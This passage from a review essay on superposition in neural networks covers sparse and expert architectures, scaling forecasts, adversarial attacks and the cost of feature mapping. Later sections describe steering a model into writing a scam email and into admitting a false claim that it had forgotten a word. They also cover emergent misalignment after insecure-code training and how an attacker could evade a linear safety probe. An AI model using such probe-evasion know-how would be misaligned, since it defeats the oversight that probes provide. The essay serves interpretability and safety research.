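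Even if experts have cleaner neurons, they all write to the same residual stream, which can be narrow for the model's size. The largest mixture-of-experts model in *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) has 30 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, while the dense Qwen2.5 32B has a width of 5,120. If both models represented the same number of features in the stream, the mixture-of-experts model would have 2.5 times as many per dimension. Interference might not rise as much, because a model that runs only a tenth of its parameters on each token may also have fewer features active. The toy experiments can't show whether it does, because their experts don't share a residual stream, and the probing studies measured only neurons. Mixture-of-experts models may therefore have less superposition in their neurons and more in their residual streams.

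### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to discourage superposition is to give a model very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share they kept, reaching about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from or write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so a model that spread a concept over many entries would use up connections it needed elsewhere.

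They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on Python code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

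The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

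These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this difference has causes other than reduced superposition, so it is a poor estimate of superposition's benefit. AI chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does this about 16 times as fast as it does other arithmetic, but models with scattered non-zero weights can't take full advantage of that speed. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

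The effect of size depends on what grows. When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero while keeping the total number of parameters fixed, the circuits got smaller but the loss rose. When they widened the model and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the loss fell. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron, and there are more possible places for those connections. In this design, a larger model can be both more capable and less tangled.

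So far, this works only on a small scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that the models would need millions of dimensions instead of thousands to avoid it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. Neither result measures the number of features per dimension.

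### Splitting neurons without adding parameters

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested more directly whether a shortage of neurons causes interference. They trained a small network, replaced each neuron with two or four new ones, and divided the original neuron's inputs among them without overlap. The new neurons also needed output weights, so the researchers deleted the smallest weights to return to the original number. They then gave this network and an unsplit copy the same extra training.

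In one task that Kong and colleagues used, a network had to decide whether at least one of eight clauses was true. Each clause was the AND of four inputs that no other clause used. A network with eight neurons was right 78.7 percent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 percent if the inputs for each clause stayed together, and to 88.7 percent if the inputs were divided at random.

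Random splitting helps because it separates clauses from each other more often than it breaks them up. Two clauses collide in a neuron only if the neuron receives all eight of their inputs. When a neuron's inputs are divided randomly between two new neurons, each new neuron has about a 1/2⁸ chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. Detecting a single clause requires only four inputs, so the number of neurons that can detect it falls by a factor of 8. A wide network still has enough neurons after this loss. But with eight original neurons, about four in ten clauses would have no neuron that received all four inputs, which may be why random splitting did less well.

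The original network in this example probably wasn't short of neurons, since it had eight neurons for eight clauses and could have answered perfectly by using one for each. Training failed to find that solution, and splitting may have helped mainly by making it easier to find. The experiments with more clauses than neurons are better evidence about superposition. With eight neurons, the gains from splitting grew until there were about 16 clauses and then levelled off. Across networks of different widths, accuracy also tended to improve more when the overlap between neurons' weights fell more.

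Splitting also improved image classifiers, and random splits did about as well as splits based on an estimate of which inputs belonged together. The improvement was largest in narrow networks and shrank as they widened. But it shrank much less when Kong and colleagues added image classes as they widened the network. This matches the results of Guo and colleagues, whose small networks had less need for superposition once they were wide enough for a fixed set of features.

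The practical gain was modest in one of the more realistic tests, where a split 32-neuron classifier matched a dense one with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights. An earlier counting argument by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, two of Kong's coauthors, suggests that if the number of parameters limits how many features a network can compute, splitting can bring the network closer to that limit but cannot raise it much. Kong and colleagues have not tested the method on transformers.

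### Designs that may encourage superposition

If superposition makes models more efficient, it might be better to encourage it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may already be happening in nGPT, a transformer design from Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024). In small networks, Liu and colleagues had found that pushing feature vectors towards length 1 produced strong superposition. Training nGPT rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length exactly 1 after every step. The model also rescales its residual stream vector after each attention and MLP update, so each layer moves that vector across the surface of a high-dimensional sphere.

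In models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training tokens than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss, and the advantage grew with the length of the texts. Each training step took longer, so the saving in time was smaller. At a text length of 4,000 tokens, nGPT needed a tenth as many steps but each took 80 percent longer, so training was about 5.6 times as fast.

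Loshchilov and Ginsburg later applied the design to mixture-of-experts models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest needed about half as many tokens as the ordinary version. Its loss on held-out text was 3.0 percent lower, compared with 3.4 percent for the smallest model, so the advantage did not clearly grow with size. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that such designs may reduce the loss by a constant factor without making it fall faster as models grow. However, Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and did not test every change separately.

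These results show that nGPT can train efficiently, but not that superposition is the reason. Unit-length vectors in the output matrix guarantee that every token has a direction, but Liu and colleagues found that this was already true of ordinary models. nGPT also learns a separate scale for each token. Loshchilov and Ginsburg note that this scale does the same job as the length of a token's vector in an ordinary transformer, so the model can still give some tokens more influence than others. Fixed lengths also make it easier to control how far each training step moves the weights, which could speed up learning without changing superposition. Neither nGPT paper compares how many features the two designs represent.

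### Growth without added width

Developers can also improve a model without changing its shape, most simply by training it on more data. If the model learns rarer features as a result, the number of features per dimension should rise. Liu and colleagues did not study this kind of growth, but they expect it to depend on how the angles between feature directions change during training, which their theory doesn't predict.

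Researchers can follow such changes with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several versions of a model at once. Each latent has a separate direction for each version. If a latent's direction is very short in one version and long in another, its feature probably appeared or disappeared between them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this method to track features across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a single dictionary to the output matrix at every checkpoint to find when groups of tokens move and in which directions.

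A crosscoder can show when a feature appears during training, but it is a poor way to count features because its number of latents is fixed. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether the number of features per dimension rises as a model of fixed width trains on more data.

The evidence on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, has the same gap. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's newly learned use of tools to one latent. This suggests that behaviour can change a lot without many new features, although one latent is not necessarily one feature. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applies crosscoders to the middle layers of models before and after further training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts latents by whether they appear only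 in the original model, only in the version trained to behave as its developers want, or in both. These methods can identify features that training strengthens or weakens, but they don't measure whether the layer has become more crowded. Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition respond differently to reinforcement learning, but they leave it to future work.

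Letting a model reason for longer before it answers does not change its weights, so the features it can represent, their directions, and the number of features per dimension stay the same. Interference can still change, because it depends on which features are active together. A model that reasons in steps has a new residual stream vector for each token it writes, and can use attention to get information from earlier ones. It may not have to hold all its intermediate results in one vector, which would reduce k, the number of features active at once. But a long chain of reasoning may also give the model more to store at each token, which would increase k.

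*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to find latents that make a reasoning model more likely to write "Wait", which it often does before reconsidering a step. These latents may help explain how the model controls its reasoning, but they don't show how many features are active at each step. No one seems to have published measurements of how k or interference changes over a long chain of reasoning.

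## Whether understanding superposition helps predict future systems

A partial theory of superposition is still useful if its forecasts come true, even though nobody can yet count the features in a large model. Understanding superposition might help researchers forecast a future model's loss, how easily an attacker can fool it, how much work it takes to inspect, and how it behaves. Forecasts of loss are the most precise but the least informative about what a model will do.

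### When extra width stops helping

Liu and colleagues predict that making models wider will eventually stop reducing loss. If the features are tokens, a model whose width equals its vocabulary size can give every token its own dimension. This eliminates interference between tokens, and with it the part of the loss that depends on width. They think language may have more independent features than tokens, in which case the gains would continue beyond that width.

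Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, is far from the point where a model's width matches its vocabulary. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives its width as 4,096 and its vocabulary as more than 128,000 tokens, so it would have to be 31 times as wide. If parameters grow as width to the power 2.52, it would need about 5,800 times as many parameters, or 47 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B has the same vocabulary and a width of 16,384, and by the same rule it would need about 70 trillion. Developers may never reach that width by adding parameters, because mixture-of-experts designs let them add parameters without adding much width.

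The power law would also break down gradually. For n tokens in m dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is about 1/m − 1/n, so a model half as wide as its vocabulary could have half the overlap that a 1/m law predicts. But at a width of 64,000, 1/m is already only 6 percent of its value for Llama 3 8B, so the departure from the power law would be small in absolute terms.

If language contains 10 million independent features instead of 128,000, Llama 3 8B would need to be about 2,400 times as wide to give each feature its own dimension, and would have about 350 million times as many parameters. Nobody is likely to build that model, so this version of the forecast is practically untestable. The token version could be tested with less compute, using models that read text one byte at a time and have a vocabulary of only about 256 entries. If tokens are the features that matter,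 interference should stop limiting such a model once it is a few hundred dimensions wide. If its loss kept falling in inverse proportion to width well beyond that, either the features are something other than tokens or the power law has a cause other than interference.

Liu and colleagues also think the loss could not fall faster than 1/m for natural language, but might for specialised tasks in which a few features are far more common than the rest. They base this on their small networks, where the exponent rose when feature frequencies dropped off more steeply, and did not test it on a language model.

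So far, the theory has mostly explained results that researchers already had. Power laws for loss were well known before anyone derived one from superposition, and the measured exponent of 0.91 is close to the predicted 1. The later formula with separate terms for width, depth and data did predict the losses of Chinchilla models held out from the fit, but those models belonged to the same family as the ones used for the fit.

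### Why loss does not give abilities

A forecaster could predict a model's loss very accurately without knowing whether the model will have an important skill, because loss is an average over all tokens and the skill may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000. Without the skill, the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of 4.6 on that token. With it, the probability is 90 percent and the loss is 0.1. Acquiring the skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00045. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 0.4 percent, or 0.008 at a loss of 2, which is about 18 times the reduction from the skill.

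Tasks with many steps cause a different problem. If a task requires 50 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a sudden change in what the model can do. Predicting when this happens requires knowing which steps the task involves and how their errors combine.

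Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in their ability to reason, but they don't test this. If they are right, superposition would help predict differences in ability that loss can't.

### How an attacker adds up small overlaps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, even though a person would say the right answer hasn't changed. Superposition is one possible explanation for why such small changes work. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so little interference reaches any one readout, and a negative bias can remove most of it. But an attacker can choose many small changes that all push the same readout in the same direction.

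For example, in the first section's layer, which has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.03. If an attacker changes each of the other 9,999 features by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the target feature, each change adds only about 0.0002 to the target, but together they add about 2.4, more than twice the strength of a fully active feature.

The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. If the squares of the changes may add up to at most η², and the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, this attack moves the target's readout by

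η√(n/m)

Without superposition, the same budget moves the readout by only η. The squared error an attacker can cause therefore grows in proportion to features per dimension, n/m, whereas ordinary interference depends on active features per dimension, k/m. Because n/m can rise while k/m falls, a wider model could be both more accurate on normal text and easier to attack. In the earlier comparison, with 20 other features active, the layer with 80,000 features in 4,000 dimensions had less than a third of the narrower layer's ordinary squared error. But its n/m is twice as large, so an attacker could move a readout about 40 percent further.

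The formula omits the bias and the ReLU, and it assumes the attacker can control every feature. Real attackers choose words or pixels, which may not let them change features as freely.

### Tests of the interference explanation

As superposition formed, the toy network of Elhage and colleagues became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks calculated from its weights. Its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the formula suggests.

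*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated this experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training 30 networks at different levels of sparsity. With the same kind of attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a more standard attack, which follows the gradient of the error, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped sharply when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

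Stevinson and colleagues made more detailed predictions. They trained small linear networks to compress the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then choose the class with the most evidence. They could recompute the correct answer after each attack, so an attack that changed the correct answer did not count as a success. To make the network choose class b over class a, the best attack changes each input in proportion to the inner product between that input's direction and w_b − w_a, where w_a and w_b are the directions the network uses to score the two classes.

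Attacks found by gradient search pointed close to the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A gradient search should find something close to it with or without superposition.

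A better test removed the superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network put the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. That experiment also widened the layer, but in another, Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and added classes, and accuracy under attack fell steadily.

One model can help predict another's weaknesses. In one set of experiments, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently when the inputs were independent, and an attack designed for one network worked on another only 5 percent of the time. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98 percent of the time. If large models trained on similar text also arrange their features similarly, researchers could learn about a closed model's weaknesses by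 studying an open one.

The theory's predictions were less accurate on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the output. For a dataset with ten classes, they compared the attacks' effects on the other classes with the effects predicted from overlaps in the output layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition therefore shaped the attacks when dimensions were scarce. But Shi and colleagues note that the transformers remained easy to attack at every width, so giving each class its own dimension did not protect them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

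### Does training for robustness reduce superposition?

If interference is a main cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should make it use less superposition. Gorton and Lewis found this in their toy networks. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the robust one had about half the average overlap. Robust networks were also harder to attack than their features per dimension alone would predict.

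They then looked at versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't count the features directly, so they measured the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders instead, and found that it was lower for more robust networks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But a network that learns to ignore fine detail may have simpler activations, which an autoencoder can reconstruct more accurately even if the network's features overlap as much as before.

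The results of Bereska and colleagues conflict with a simple version of this theory, because adversarial training lowered their entropy-based feature count only in networks with little capacity to spare. Both findings could be correct, because ResNet18 has to distinguish 1,000 kinds of image in the experiment by Gorton and Lewis, which may leave it little spare capacity. If so, Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce its number of features. Neither study measured interference directly in a large network, so they don't show whether robust networks have less of it.

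Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, developers face an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and the efficiency of superposition, which lets a network do the work of a larger one. Designs that encourage superposition for efficiency would then make models less robust, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such designs could also make models harder to interpret.

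### Are larger models more robust?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They trained each model to classify texts, then searched for a short string of tokens that would change its answer when added to the end of a text.

The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. The trends were weaker in Qwen2.5.

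When models were trained against attacks, larger ones needed fewer examples to become robust, although their training took more computing power. In a separate test of safety-trained chat models, larger ones were consistently harder to trick into answering harmful questions. At every size studied, the attacker still gained more than the defender when both doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse.

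These results are hard to relate to superposition. The classifiers had only two possible answers, so the output layer was not crowded. Interference would have to come from features in earlier layers, and Howe and colleagues did not count those features. The formula above predicts that larger models should be easier to attack if features per dimension in those layers rise with model size, and harder to attack if they fall. The mixed results do not favour either prediction, and safety training could easily hide both effects if its own effect depends on model size.

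### The cost of mapping a model's features

For inspection, a lot depends on whether the number of features grows faster than the model. Templeton and colleagues note that, for a given layer width, the computing power needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Wider activations also cost more to process. As described earlier, the number of activations an autoencoder needs seems to grow in proportion to its latents. The cost for one layer is therefore roughly proportional to

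width × (number of latents)²

A model with 100 times as many parameters would again be about 6.2 times as wide and 2.6 times as deep. If developers also train it on 100 times as much text, training takes about 10,000 times as much compute. The table shows how the compute needed to map every layer would change if the number of latents has to grow in proportion to the number of features. It leaves out the compute needed to run the model to collect activations.

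| How the number of features grows | Features in each layer | Cost of mapping all layers | Mapping cost relative to training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in any layer | unchanged | 16 times | 1/600 of its former level |
| In proportion to width | 6.2 times | 620 times | 1/16 |
| Each layer in proportion to √N | 10 times | 1,600 times | 1/6 |
| Total in proportion to N, spread over the layers | 39 times | 24,000 times | 2.4 times |
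| Each layer in proportion to N | 100 times | 160,000 times | 16 times |

A developer who spent a fixed share of the training budget on inspection could map a growing share of the features in the first three cases, but a shrinking share in the last two. Researchers do not yet know which case is closest to the truth, and this may be the most practical reason to find out how features per dimension change with model size.

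A full map of Claude 3 Sonnet would already take more computing power than training the model did, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms. They suggest building autoencoders as mixtures of experts, so that adding latents takes less computation, or using gradients from the model to learn rare features from less data. Even incomplete maps can require a lot of computing power. According to Shi and colleagues, making the first Gemma Scope collection, which covers models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

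The outlook is much better if neurons are the right units, as Cammarata argues. Researchers don't have to search for neurons, and in this example their number grows only 16-fold. If an AI agent can describe each neuron for a fixed price, describing them all costs 16 times as much, far less than the growth in training cost. But this approach leaves the residual stream unexplained, and it may be harder to describe how neurons interact, because the number of pairs grows about 260-fold.

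Researchers also have to describe the features they find. If describing one latent costs a cent, describing the 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary would cost $120,000, and describing a billion would cost $10 million. A large company could afford either, but checking the descriptions and working out what the features do in combination could cost far more.

### From features to behaviour

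Most feature-level experiments change a model and then check whether its behaviour changes as expected. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. They noticed that a latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When they set this latent to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a latent for scam emails made Sonnet write a scam email, which it normally refused to do.

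These results show that the latents can affect what Sonnet does, but not how often it would deceive anyone if the latents were left unchanged. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They also chose examples that worked and adjusted the strength of each change by hand.

Shi and colleagues describe a more demanding experiment by Marks and others, who trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, relied on 67 latents. A person inspected them and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On new data where gender did not predict profession, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24 to 76 percent. Switching off 55 random latents made no difference. By inspecting the latents, the person could tell how the classifier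 would fail on data unlike its training data before anyone tested it there. But the person knew what kind of flaw to look for, and the task had only one flaw.

Another experiment in their survey uses the overlap between features directly. Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that superposition causes this. If training strengthens one feature by adding a small multiple of its direction wᵢ to the activations, the readout of another feature with direction wⱼ changes by the same multiple of wᵢ·wⱼ. Strengthening a feature for insecure code would then also strengthen harmful features with overlapping directions.

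Their theory predicts that training data that cause wider misbehaviour should activate features close to harmful ones. They found this pattern in five models from three developers. When they removed the half of a mixed dataset closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned answers from Gemma 2 2B fell from 87 to 57. Removing a random half helped less. But asking a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about as well as the geometric method, so there is little reason to measure features if the only goal is safer training data. The features may overlap because their meanings are related, rather than because the model lacks room to keep them apart.

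Predictions are less accurate when they must distinguish between similar latents. Anthropic's May 2026 circuits update tested whether a language model could tell which of three to five similar latents would steer an answer. The latents came from a model that is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the computation of the MLPs. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. The language model scored 0.46 when given examples of text that activated each latent, and 0.36 when also given information about the latent's output tokens and later connections. A description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what it does, at least for closely related features.

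None of these experiments predicts how an unexamined model will behave. Even the pattern that Minegishi and colleagues found has to be measured again in each new model, because researchers don't know in advance which features the model will have or how they will overlap.

### Autoencoders and simple probes

A researcher who wants to detect or control a particular concept may not need a list of features. A linear probe trained on labelled examples may be enough. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and use the difference as the concept's direction.

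Since 2025, comparisons that Shi and colleagues review have mostly favoured such methods. Wu and others tested 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, and both methods detected them better than autoencoder latents did. For steering, they scored each method from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, the text was fluent and the model still followed its instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, the difference of averages 0.24 and autoencoder latents 0.17. Kantamneni and others found that an ordinary probe did better on average in every condition they tested where autoencoders might have an advantage, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data.

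Some of the gap comes from choosing the wrong latents. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose the latents for the steering test, which greatly improved the scores, though prompting still did better. Templeton and colleagues had found autoencoders more useful than probes in a few case studies on Sonnet, but built each probe from only a handful of examples. In the profession experiment, another simple method, which compared activations with 20 hand-chosen keywords, did worse than editing latents in Pythia-70M (68 percent against 76) but much better in Gemma 2 2B (87 against 50).

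These tests give probes an important advantage because the researcher already knows which concept to look for. An autoencoder learns without labels, so it may reveal concepts that nobody thought of, such as the internal-conflict latent, which Templeton and colleagues did not expect. They also point out that one autoencoder provides millions of candidates, while each probe may need its own dataset. In an audit of an unfamiliar model, finding unexpected concepts could matter more than accuracy on known ones. The studies by Wu and Kantamneni do not measure how often autoencoders reveal an important problem that other methods miss.

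Superposition also remains relevant when probes succeed, because a probe is a linear readout and interference affects it in the same way. If many other features overlap with the probe's direction, an attacker could activate many of them at once to hide a concept from the probe or trigger a false alarm. A test on ordinary text would probably not reveal this weakness, because few of those features are active together. The amount of superposition could therefore help predict how far to trust a probe under attack, even without a list of the features.

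### Is superposition worth studying now?

The strongest reason to study superposition now is that several forecasts depend on quantities that researchers could measure in existing models. The work needed to map future models depends on how the number of features grows, and the risk of interference depends on how many are active at once. Researchers can already study public models of several sizes and check their methods on small networks with known features. They can also use the theory to rule out some guarantees. For example, if a layer is much too narrow for its number of active features, no set of linear monitors can be accurate on every combination of those features.

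One objection is that features are the wrong unit. Some concepts may lie on curves, and a few directions may affect behaviour far more than the rest. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 report in which Gurnee and others isolated a part of each concept's representation that made up 6 or 7 percent of its variance. Replacing this part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the representation did so in 5 percent. If a few directions do matter this much, most of the features in a complete list would hardly affect the model's answers.

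This weakens the case for mapping everything, but understanding overlap is still necessary because concepts that occupy several dimensions can interfere with each other if there are too many for the available space. Shi and colleagues also point out that autoencoders can fail even without superposition, so an autoencoder's failure is not evidence against superposition. A better unit of analysis might make the forecasts more accurate without changing the geometry behind them.

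Another objection is that future systems may have different architectures. A study of a transformer that forecasts time series found little sign that it needed superposition. Shi and colleagues know of no large-scale test of superposition in language models that replace attention with a recurrent memory. A recurrent network may also have to store values of the same feature from several time steps. If it must reproduce each of n features after a delay of τ steps, it must track n(τ + 1) values instead of n. The limits on packing directions into a space still apply, but the network has to pack different things. Measurements from today's transformers may therefore apply poorly to future systems, though the measurement methods could still be useful. Studying several architectures would show which results are general.

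No method guarantees a complete list of the concepts a model represents, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens may have no latent in any autoencoder that is practical to train, yet it could matter a great deal if, for instance, it triggers a hidden behaviour. The problem remains when researchers study larger units. When Ameisen and others traced the computations of an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39 percent of the influence they measured passed through errors that the latents did not explain. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability might one day provide a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that behaves well in training will also do so in use. To build such a test, researchers would need to know what their methods miss.

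An incomplete list of features is enough for some purposes. Repairing the profession classifier did not require knowing every feature in Pythia-70M, and a latent that reveals one real flaw is useful whatever else the list leaves out. Finding no flaws is much less conclusive, because the list may omit the relevant features. To make such a result more informative, researchers could plant known flaws, including rare ones, in test models and measure how many each method finds. Including probes and ordinary behavioural tests in the comparison would also show whether studying features is worth the extra work.
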